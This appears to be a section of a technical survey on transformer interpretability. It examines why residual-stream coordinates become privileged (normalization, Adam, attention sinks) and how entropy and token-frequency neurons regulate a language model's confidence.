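Even the networks with the most dedicated neurons kept a group of highly polysemantic ones. There were 65 of these when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Together they raised each output slightly, in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature. A dedicated neuron with a negative bias outputs zero when the signal is weak, because a weak signal is probably interference. But the feature may still be present, so the best estimate of its strength is slightly above zero. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the polysemantic neurons mainly adjust the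 network's confidence in its output.

These neurons have positive biases, which keep them mostly in the range where the ReLU is linear. They are polysemantic because, by the rotation argument, nothing ties neurons to single features when they act linearly as a group.

This network uses dedicated neurons to represent features and shared neurons to adjust confidence. A control unit can therefore be polysemantic, and nothing in these toy models makes a control signal more likely than other signals to get its own neuron. To get one, it would need high importance, a suitable density, or interference that is hard to filter, and it would also have to pass through a part of the network where the axes are special.

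## Whether normalization or the optimizer privileges coordinates in the residual stream

Inside an MLP, the activation function favors features that line up with neurons. The residual stream has no activation function of its own, but in trained transformers a few of its coordinates still take values far larger than the rest, and they are the same few on almost every input. This conflicts with the rotation argument, which implies that coordinates should be interchangeable when there is no activation function.

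Some of these outlier coordinates are large on most tokens (words or word fragments). Others have extreme values, called massive activations, on only one or a few tokens, usually the first token of the text. A common definition, cited in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), is a value above 100 that is at least 1,000 times the median in its layer.

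### Which steps depend on the axes

Rotating the residual stream leaves the loss unchanged if the weight matrices that write to it and read from it rotate to match. A feature should therefore point in an essentially random direction and add about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. With 1,280 coordinates, a feature of size 100 would add about 2.8 to a typical coordinate.

Normalization complicates this argument. Most transformers rescale the vector before each layer reads it, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, write both as

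Norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − cμ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the coordinates, σ is the root mean square of x − cμ, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm uses c = 1, while RMSNorm uses c = 0 and has no bias β. Each coordinate has its own learned gain γ, which starts at 1.

For x = (4, 0, 2, 2), LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 2, to get (2, −2, 0, 0), then divides by the standard deviation, 1.41, to get (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides x by its root mean square, 2.45, to get (1.63, 0, 0.82, 0.82). Each method then multiplies every coordinate by its own gain.

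| Step | Does it commute with a rotation? |
|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | Only if the rotation leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place |
| Divide by the root mean square | Yes, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length |
| Multiply by the gains | For every rotation only if all gains are equal |
| Add the bias | Yes, if the bias rotates too |

Layer normalization subtracts the mean, which removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). This direction makes the same angle with every axis, so removing it favours no coordinate. The gains scale each coordinate separately. The next weight matrix can absorb them, so they don't restrict what the network can compute in rotated axes, but they may still affect what it learns.

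### Testing normalization and numerical precision

The programmer Tim Dettmers reported coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why such large values fall on single coordinates. They studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream, and counted any value above 6 in magnitude as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded this threshold at least once in a large test batch.

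They also used kurtosis because it needs no arbitrary threshold. Earlier sections measured the kurtosis of one feature across many inputs, but here it is measured across all the coordinates of one token's vector, then averaged over tokens. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space behave like Gaussian samples, and sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so a stream without special axes should have a kurtosis of 3. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and one has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

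The kurtosis of the model's residual stream vectors was far above 3 in most layers, but almost exactly 3 after the same vectors were randomly rotated. A kurtosis above 3 shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule that out.

To test whether LayerNorm privileges coordinates, Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned gain for the whole vector, so that every step of the normalization commutes with rotation. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

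The researchers then tested whether numerical precision privileges coordinates. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss by far less than a different random seed would. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. One model used the same rotation for all layers, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and write. Both matched the original model's loss and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream.

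With the shared rotation, rotating the vectors back into the axes in which the layers compute restored the outliers to nearly full strength, whereas independent rotations left only weak traces of them. The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weights and become large only when the layers share those axes.

That left the optimizer, Adam, which turns gradients into weight changes. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the privileged coordinates to Adam because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation they had not ruled out.

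### How Adam scales each weight separately

The gradient g records how quickly the loss changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

−η m/(√v + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and mainly prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays the same, m/√v is 1 or −1 however small the gradient is.

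Suppose two weights have the constant gradient (3, 0.1). SGD moves them in that proportion, while Adam moves both by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.05, 2.19), and Adam moves along (1, 1) in the new axes. In the original axes, this step is along (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't change. The loss and the gradient are the same in both cases, so Adam's step differs only because of the choice of axes.

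With SGD, rotating the gradient just rotates the step. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* and note that it also holds with momentum, a running average of past gradients. With Adam, they found that a GPT-2 model trained 16 percent more slowly in randomly rotated axes than in the ordinary ones. Axes calculated from the gradients worked better still, so the ordinary axes are not the best ones for Adam.

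McClendon and colleagues explain part of how one coordinate comes to dominate. Weight decay shrinks the weights that write to a large coordinate, so the gradient has to keep pushing them up. In the language model Pythia-410m, the raw gradient's push was about 0.0001, but it had to exceed 0.01 to offset the decay. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a small but persistent gradient is divided by a similarly small number. After this division, the push on the large coordinates was above 0.01, while the push on randomly chosen coordinates stayed near zero.

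### Changing the optimizer

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested Adam directly by training GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters with different optimizers. RMSProp keeps Adam's running average of squared gradients but not its average of the gradients themselves. OrthoAdam, which they designed, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, performs Adam's averaging and division in the rotated axes, and then rotates the resulting step back. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

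| Normalization | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | Adam | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | SGD with momentum, 8 times the steps | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | SGD, 8 times the steps | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
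| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | OrthoAdam | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| LayerNorm | OrthoAdam | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The plain SGD model was a much worse language model, so its low kurtosis could mean that it had not learned enough to develop outliers. The model trained with momentum makes this unlikely because it had the lowest perplexity in the table, though it also had eight times as much training as the Adam models. In a comparison at equal loss, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps.

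OrthoAdam is the cleanest test because it changes only the axes along which Adam scales its updates and takes no longer to train. When the model used a single gain, OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity, but they returned in full when each coordinate had its own gain. The experiment by Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can form without separate gains, but it didn't rule out that separate gains also cause them. In these models, either separate gains or Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate was enough to produce outliers. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) had already reported that LayerNorm's learned gains amplify outliers in certain coordinates.

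All the models in the table also used softmax-1, a modified form of attention, the operation by which a token draws information from earlier tokens. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so when a token has nothing useful to draw on, most of the weight typically goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Softmax-1 lets the weights add up to less than 1. Kaul and colleagues separated its effect from the optimizer's in 130-million-parameter models that they trained for longer.

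| Changes to the model | Kurtosis on the first token | Kurtosis on other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 |
| Softmax-1 | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 |
| Both | 10 | 7 |

Changing the optimizer removes most of the outliers on ordinary tokens, but the first token's extreme values mostly remain unless the attention mechanism is changed too. So an explanation of outlier coordinates may not explain these massive activations.

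Developers also no longer train every large model with Adam alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon rescales a gradient matrix along its singular directions instead of weight by weight. These directions rotate with the gradient, so Muon's scaling favours no coordinate. But developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam, and the embeddings write directly to the residual stream. McClendon and colleagues cite a stronger case, in which Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an optimizer chosen to avoid special axes, and the usual outliers did not appear.

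Switching optimizers late seems to help less. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an Adam-trained vision model with Muon, but its MLP activations still had large outliers. They attribute outliers to long training with Adam, and found them more severe in more extensively trained models.

### Removing normalization while keeping Adam

He et al. first compared several kinds of normalization, including one without learned gains. Outliers formed with every kind and were most extreme in the version without gains. They then built a transformer block without the usual normalization layers. To keep training stable, they scaled down each layer's contribution to the residual stream and normalized only certain vectors inside attention.

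They compute kurtosis differently from the measure above, taking the root mean square of each coordinate over all inputs before comparing coordinates, so the lowest possible value is 1. In seven-billion-parameter models trained with Adam, kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model but stayed below 10 with the new block, at the same loss. Adam alone is therefore not enough to produce extreme outliers.

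The optimizer still made a large difference. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, replacing Adam with SOAP, which applies Adam in rotated axes learned during training, lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved the perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. This model had a separate gain for each coordinate. Such gains had brought the outliers back with OrthoAdam, so their effect seems to depend on the rest of the setup. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight separately.

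An identity in the same paper helps to explain this interaction. Let X be a table of activations with n inputs as rows and d coordinates as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and let K be the kurtosis. Then

n²d·K + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σₐ,ᵦ (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ²

The right-hand side is large when different inputs have similar vectors. Rotating the axes does not change it, but does change how the left-hand side is divided between kurtosis, K, and correlations among coordinates. Suppose every input has the same vector. If that vector lies along one coordinate, K equals d and the correlations are zero. If it is spread evenly over all coordinates, K is 1 and the correlations account for the rest of the left-hand side.

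In the standard models trained with Adam, the layers where inputs looked most alike also had the highest kurtosis. The identity suggests that the architecture and the task determine how much the inputs have in common, and that the optimizer influences whether this common part falls on a few coordinates.

### What a large value might be for

Normalization lets a network use one large coordinate to shrink all the others. Imagine a vector with 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100. Its root mean square is 3.32, so RMSNorm reduces the ordinary coordinates to 0.30, whereas without the outlier they would have stayed at 1. RMSNorm also reduces the outlier to about 30, and a gain of 0.004 would reduce it further to 0.12. The outlier would then contribute very little directly, but the other coordinates would still be smaller because of it.

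Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that language models use outlier coordinates in this way. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, one coordinate was large on all tokens, and its gain fell as low as 0.004 while most other gains stayed near 1. They then tried to remove the outliers from models with two billion parameters.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
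|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| RMSNorm replaced by a tanh on each coordinate | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping at 100 made training diverge. The gates are small learned networks that rescale activations directly, so outliers are less necessary for rescaling. Adding the gates reduced the outliers and improved the loss, even though the optimizer was still Adam. Applying a tanh to each coordinate makes the axes special, but the largest activations were far smaller, so axes can be special without such large activations.

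These experiments are good evidence that standard models use their outliers, but not that a model needs them to perform well. Gates can replace them, and the block by He and colleagues matched the standard loss without the usual normalization. Qiu and colleagues also leave open why rescaling helps training.

Large values may also regulate learning. A normalization layer scales the gradient passing backwards through it in proportion to 1/σ. The first token receives gradients from every later token that attends to it, and a large σ limits their sum. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever coordinate they removed, and removing the largest one changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent. The damping depends on the token's overall size rather than on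 any particular coordinate.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested another possible cause. The residual stream serves as working memory and also carries the model's output, and massive activations might be a makeshift solution to the conflict between these roles. Vemula split it into a scratch stream, which layers could overwrite, and a protected stream, which layers could only add to and which supplied the output. If the conflict were the cause, the protected stream should have had no outliers.

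In models with 290 million parameters, the protected stream still had an unusually large coordinate, at 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. On the first token, this coordinate was 3.4 times its average over all tokens, compared with 1.0 times in the standard model. Penalizing writes to the protected stream more heavily raised the first-token ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the pattern probably serves a function but does not identify it.

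The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Vemula trained only one model per configuration, and always used the same optimizer, so the experiment can't test Adam's role. Another model in the comparison, which normalized certain vectors inside attention, reached a similar perplexity with a ratio of 6.8 and a first-token value only 0.13 times the average, so that level of performance didn't require a strong outlier on the first token. The outlier also doesn't always return. In *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), a standard model developed massive activations after its seventh layer, but two models with redesigned residual connections showed no notable ones.

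Large values persist partly because the residual stream is a running sum. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to one or two early blocks, whose output remains in the stream until late blocks cancel it. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing one layer's MLP made the large values fade in deeper layers, while removing only the RMSNorm before it did not. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in image models and in a simple MLP with residual connections. Without those connections, massive activations still formed early but mostly did not persist into later layers.

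### Whether the two accounts conflict

Normalization and attention explain why a large component is useful, and Adam could determine which axis it lies along. RMSNorm's division depends only on a vector's length, so a large component rescales the others by the same amount whichever direction it points in. The gradient damping also depends on length.

Training runs support this separation. McClendon and colleagues found that three Pythia-410m models trained from different random seeds shared none of their three largest coordinates on the sink token. In the run they followed in detail, the final three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The function doesn't require a particular coordinate, and small early differences probably decide which ones grow. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues show that the stream doesn't need large coordinates at all. With a shared rotation, their large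 components were spread over the stream's coordinates, and the models performed just as well.

Separate gains might somewhat favor using a single coordinate, because one gain near zero can suppress a large component only if it lies along that gain's coordinate. This could explain why outliers returned when Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with separate gains. Such alignment isn't strictly necessary, because the next weight matrix can learn to filter out any direction.

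Kaul and colleagues suggest that outlier coordinates are artifacts of the optimizer with no meaningful content, whereas Qiu and colleagues consider the rescaling these coordinates provide essential for stable training. Low kurtosis can't settle this, because a large component no longer raises kurtosis once it is rotated to spread across many coordinates. In the 130-million-parameter models with a single gain, OrthoAdam lowered the largest activation from 432 to 43.5. But a component of size 432 spread evenly over 768 coordinates, the usual width for a GPT-2 of this size, would add only about 16 to each. The large component may therefore have disappeared or only moved off the axes. Comparing the lengths of the activation vectors and their largest shared direction with and without OrthoAdam would distinguish the two.

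### A large coordinate is not a dedicated feature

A coordinate can be large without being dedicated to one feature. If its value is 100 + 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂, nearly all of its size comes from the constant, but its variation comes from two features. The constant alone wouldn't need a dedicated dimension, because a bias can cancel its effect on other readings. A feature with a dedicated dimension can also have small values, because capacity depends on its overlap with other features, not on the size of its values.

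High kurtosis across coordinates shows that a vector's magnitude is spread unevenly among them. It doesn't identify a dedicated feature, because several features could contribute to the largest entry.

The near-zero gains are more suggestive of a dedicated dimension, because a layer that suppresses a coordinate can read very little from it, which makes that coordinate less useful for storing other features. An outlier coordinate used for rescaling could then be both a control unit and a dedicated dimension. Confirming this would require measuring how much the directions of other features overlap with that coordinate.

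## How confidence neurons work and why they might be dedicated

A language model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Shrinking the gaps between logits makes the prediction less confident without changing which token comes first. Some neurons in the last MLP mainly affect confidence in this way. Because they adjust confidence instead of signalling content, they are control units, and researchers can use them to test whether such units tend to get a neuron or a dimension of their own.

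### From a longer vector to a smaller gap

If x is the final residual stream vector, the logits are W_U·LayerNorm(x), where the unembedding matrix W_U has one row for each token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a group of last-layer neurons called entropy neurons, named for the entropy of the output distribution, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over tokens.

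An entropy neuron adds a vector to x that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero, so it hardly changes any logit directly. But the vector makes x longer, so LayerNorm shrinks every other component of x, as it does when an outlier coordinate is large, which shrinks all the logits.

Suppose x has length 10, its coordinates average zero, and two tokens have logits that differ by 2, so the higher-scoring token has probability 0.88. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to x, which makes the new length √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5. LayerNorm therefore divides by a number 1.25 times as large, which reduces the logit gap from 2 to 1.6 and the top probability from 0.88 to 0.83.

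This raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.18 if the top token is correct and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.78 if the other token is correct. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss when predictions like this one are right less than about 86 percent of the time.

An entropy neuron has to write a long vector to have much influence, because when two vectors are at right angles, the squares of their lengths add. Adding a length of 2 instead of 7.5 would lengthen the vector only to 10.2 and leave the gap at 1.96.

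### Finding the neurons and testing the mechanism

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, came across an entropy neuron while looking at neurons with unusually large weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so they expected such neurons to be useful. The entropy neuron, in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model, had less effect on the differences between logits than any other neuron in the model. When they fixed its activation at high values, the LayerNorm divisor and the output entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same.

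Stolfo and colleagues used the same two criteria, large output weights and little effect on logit differences. To measure the second, they calculated the cosine between a neuron's output vector and each token's row of W_U, then took the variance of those cosines. They used the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

They then tested whether the neurons work through LayerNorm. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average (mean ablation) and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value. For example, if the loss changes by 0.010 when the divisor can vary and by 0.002 when it is held fixed, LayerNorm accounts for 80 percent of the effect.

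Holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. LayerNorm accounted for about 80 percent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, and GPT-2 Medium showed the same general pattern. It accounted for only 30 to 40 percent in two Pythia models and Gemma 2B, so the simple mechanism describes those neurons less well.

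The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it responds to each of a set of perpendicular directions. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop almost to zero after about the 755th. Stolfo and colleagues found that the six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the last dozen or so directions, which they call an effective null space.

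Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, selected entropy neurons in five models of up to eight billion parameters, and these made up at most 2 in 1,000 neurons in the last layer. In Llama-3-8B their output weights were smaller than those of other neurons, so large weights aren't a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. The size of the null space depends on where researchers set the cutoff. Tighidet and colleagues count 40 directions in GPT-2, while Stolfo and colleagues used 12 in their main comparison.

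### Hedging on ordinary text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model already predicted well and rose on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss.

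The neuron also responds to repetition. Attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that it will continue the same way. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice, limiting the neuron lowered the entropy during the second copy by up to 70 percent, compared with up to 20 percent in natural text with repeated phrases. Switching off one induction head significantly lowered the neuron's activation, and switching off two more lowered it further.

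*INTRYGUE* (2026) reports a similar effect in a question-answering task. Mean-ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the generated text, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

Entropy neurons don't account for the change in confidence that occurs when additional training turns a model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights.

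### Models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing the LayerNorm divisor, they should stop working when the divisor is constant. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) showed that GPT-2 Small could adapt to a constant divisor with little loss of performance. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each divisor with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went. As a control, they fine-tuned ordinary versions for the same number of training steps.

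The same three neurons were the strongest entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without LayerNorm. Mean-ablating each neuron increased the loss in the original model. The effect was much smaller in the control and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm.

The control shows that fine-tuning alone weakens these neurons, but the complete loss of effect still supports the proposed mechanism. With a constant divisor, a last-layer neuron can influence the output only through its direct contribution to the logits, so the result shows that this contribution was negligible for all three neurons.

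The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened. These figures compare the modified model with the original, so some of the difference could come from fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large to come only from losing the entropy neurons, since other parts of the network must now handle inputs whose size varies more.

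### Neurons that adjust confidence through token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues found a second kind of confidence neuron, the token frequency neuron, which acts on the logits directly. When a language model is very uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. The researchers took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives a direction in logit space. Token frequency neurons move the logits along this direction.

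Suppose a neuron adds 0.1 times each token's log frequency to that token's logit. If one token is 100 times as common as another, its logit rises by 0.46 relative to the other's, and its relative odds rise by a factor of about 1.6. This makes the model less confident if it had favoured the rarer token, but more confident if it had favoured the common one. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token frequency neuron affects confidence by making particular tokens more likely.

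Stolfo and colleagues measured this mechanism by ablating neurons while holding constant the logits' component along the frequency direction. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, this direction accounted for about 60 percent of the effect of the strongest token frequency neurons.

One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, even though the output moves closer to the overall token frequencies when its activation rises. This happens because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequencies justify, so moving towards those frequencies makes common tokens less likely.

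### Neurons that recur across training runs

Confidence neurons might be accidents of a particular training run. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated this after using a random matrix to mix the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

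About 1.3 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) were universal, compared with about 4 percent in GPT-2 Small. Most universal neurons responded to something recognizable, such as a particular word, a comma in the previous position, or medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons during training and found that over 80 percent were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the loss.

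Gurnee and colleagues examined weights and found similar entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The neurons serve the same function in both models, though they may not activate on the same tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that can switch off an attention head by increasing its attention to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. A head that attends only to this token does almost nothing, because in the median head of their GPT-2 Medium model, the token contributes a vector about one-nineteenth as long as the average for other tokens.

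Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.2 and the other tokens a total of 0.8. If a neuron raises the first token's attention score by 3, that token's weight grows to about 0.83 and the others' total falls to about 0.17. The other tokens then contribute about a fifth as much as before, in the same proportions. The neuron scales down the head's output much as an entropy neuron scales down the logits. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the effect by removing one neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, which reduced attention to the first token and increased the head's output.

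### Density, importance and overlap

Density, importance or interference could each explain why a confidence signal is separate from other features.

Density is the least convincing explanation, because individual entropy neurons can be more selective than the total confidence signal. One in GPT-2 Small is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a long repetition, when there is still little evidence that the text will continue to repeat. The total signal may well vary on every token, since every prediction has some level of confidence.

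Universal neurons don't support the density explanation either. They are active less often than other neurons in their layer, and their inputs have high kurtosis, while the inputs of other neurons look roughly Gaussian. The capacity argument could still hold, because a polysemantic neuron can be active often by responding to many rare features. A neuron's density is therefore a poor guide to the density of any feature it carries.

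The evidence for importance is stronger but indirect. Training preserves the large weights of most entropy neurons despite weight decay, and ablating the neurons increases the loss. However, these effects aren't the same as importance in the toy model, which is how much an error of a given size adds to the loss. The models without LayerNorm give a rough idea of the scale. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.025 higher than the control on the validation text. Other parts of the network may have compensated, but the model can evidently do without its entropy neurons with only a small increase in loss.

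Overlap has the clearest evidence because it is directly visible in the output weights. In the worked example, suppose the direction that separates the two tokens has length 1 and x has a component of 2 along it. If the neuron's vector had a cosine of 0.05 with this direction, the gap would become about 1.9 or 1.3, depending on the sign, instead of 1.6. The neuron would then change the model's preference between the tokens as well as its confidence. Even a small overlap causes a lot of interference because an entropy neuron has to write a long vector.

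Entropy neurons can also affect which answer a model gives. Dividing all logits by the same number can't change which is highest, so a neuron that wrote only to a true null space could not change the answer of a model that always picks the top token and has no bias in its final normalization. Tighidet and colleagues gave models false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", and recorded whether the next answer repeated the statement, matched the model's own knowledge or did neither. Mean-ablating the entropy neurons changed the category of between 0.1 and 1 percent of answers. Setting them to unusually high values changed 99.5 percent of the answers in Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm without a bias. The neurons' small direct effect on the logits can change the answer when their values are far outside the usual range.

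The other control units show that adjusting confidence doesn't in itself require separation. A token frequency neuron works by changing logits, so it has to overlap with the directions that determine them. A neuron that switches off an attention head has to write in a direction that head responds to. Entropy neurons need little overlap with the logits because they work by changing the vector's length.

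### Is the separate space costly?

In the toy model, giving a feature its own dimension prevents other features from using it. Entropy neurons may avoid this tradeoff by using spare dimensions. If the unembedding matrix already maps a direction to almost zero, writing to it displaces no information about tokens and causes little interference, even if the signal is neither important nor dense.

This does not explain why the space exists. GPT-2 Small could in principle use those dozen directions to distinguish tokens more precisely, and Stolfo and colleagues found it striking that training left them almost unused. Training may have set them aside, giving up that capacity because regulating confidence was more useful. That would be the kind of dedication the toy model describes. Or the directions may have become nearly unused for another reason, and the entropy neurons only later came to use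 them.

Stolfo and colleagues have some evidence that dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero, is a separate cause. They compared versions of Pythia 160M trained with and without it. The singular values of the unembedding matrix were generally lower with dropout, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest. Dropout tends to make networks store information redundantly, which could leave some directions with little to add. But they compared a single pair of models, and they only hypothesize that the larger null space makes entropy neurons more likely to form.

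A model trained from the start with a constant divisor would be a better test. Entropy neurons would have no function in such a model, so if its null space were still the usual size, something else would have to be the cause.

Earlier layers can still use these directions for other purposes, because only the unembedding matrix has to ignore them. Stolfo and colleagues cite work by Nicola Cancedda that links the same directions to attention sinks.

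Sharing these directions still causes some interference, because anything that earlier layers leave in them also affects the length of the vector. If earlier layers leave a component of 3 along the direction in which the neuron adds 7.5, the gap falls to about 1.4 instead of 1.6. If the component is −3, the gap falls only to about 1.8. This interference changes the confidence adjustment but not the ranking of tokens.

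### Several neurons, one direction

An output direction can be dedicated to confidence even if no single neuron is. GPT-2 Small has at least six entropy neurons that write to its small null space. Adjusting a vector's length takes only one direction, and neurons that share a direction have a larger combined effect. In the worked example, the gap falls to 1.1 if two neurons each add 7.5 along the same direction, but only to 1.4 if they write at right angles to each other.

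Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose output vector points almost opposite to the entropy neuron's, with a cosine of −0.886. Increasing its activation lowered the entropy. This is possible only if the residual stream already has a component along that direction for the neuron to cancel, since either neuron on its own would make the residual stream vector longer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may maintain one or more global directions for uncertainty. They also saw cases where increasing the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

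A dedicated neuron must also respond to only one feature. Entropy neurons are identified by their output weights and effects, and a neuron with a single effect can still respond to several unrelated situations. The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is active both on repeated text and on the "Mes" example. These could be two cases of one feature, such as likely overconfidence, or two separate triggers. Separate triggers are a realistic possibility, since the networks of Jermyn and colleagues contained polysemantic neurons that adjusted confidence.

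Gurnee and colleagues often found several universal neurons that responded to the same word or letter, which also complicates the idea of a dedicated neuron. Few of these neurons had nearly identical weights. The apparent duplicates may differ in the rarer features they represent, or they may make independent errors that partly cancel out. In either case, a feature's importance doesn't determine how many neurons it gets.

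### An uncertainty direction along one coordinate

Confidence signals can also line up with a coordinate of the residual stream, even though no activation function there favours the axes. An exploratory forum post describes a model the size of GPT-2 Small in which coordinate 275 of 768 came to represent uncertainty during the first 600 training steps. A vector that was nonzero only in that coordinate made the model predict roughly the overall token frequencies. Neurons in the last MLP could therefore lower confidence by making the coordinate more negative and raise it by making the coordinate less negative. This mechanism is closer to that of token frequency neurons than entropy neurons, because the coordinate affects the logits directly through the output matrix.

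The post traces the alignment to the random starting values. The word "the" made up 3.4 percent of the training text and started at −3.7 on this coordinate, which made the coordinate's average unusually negative. In the first step, the output weights of tokens that often follow "the" shifted in the same direction. In the second, the MLPs pushed 98 percent of the activations further in that direction, and the process then reinforced itself. The model had no output bias that could have represented token frequencies instead.

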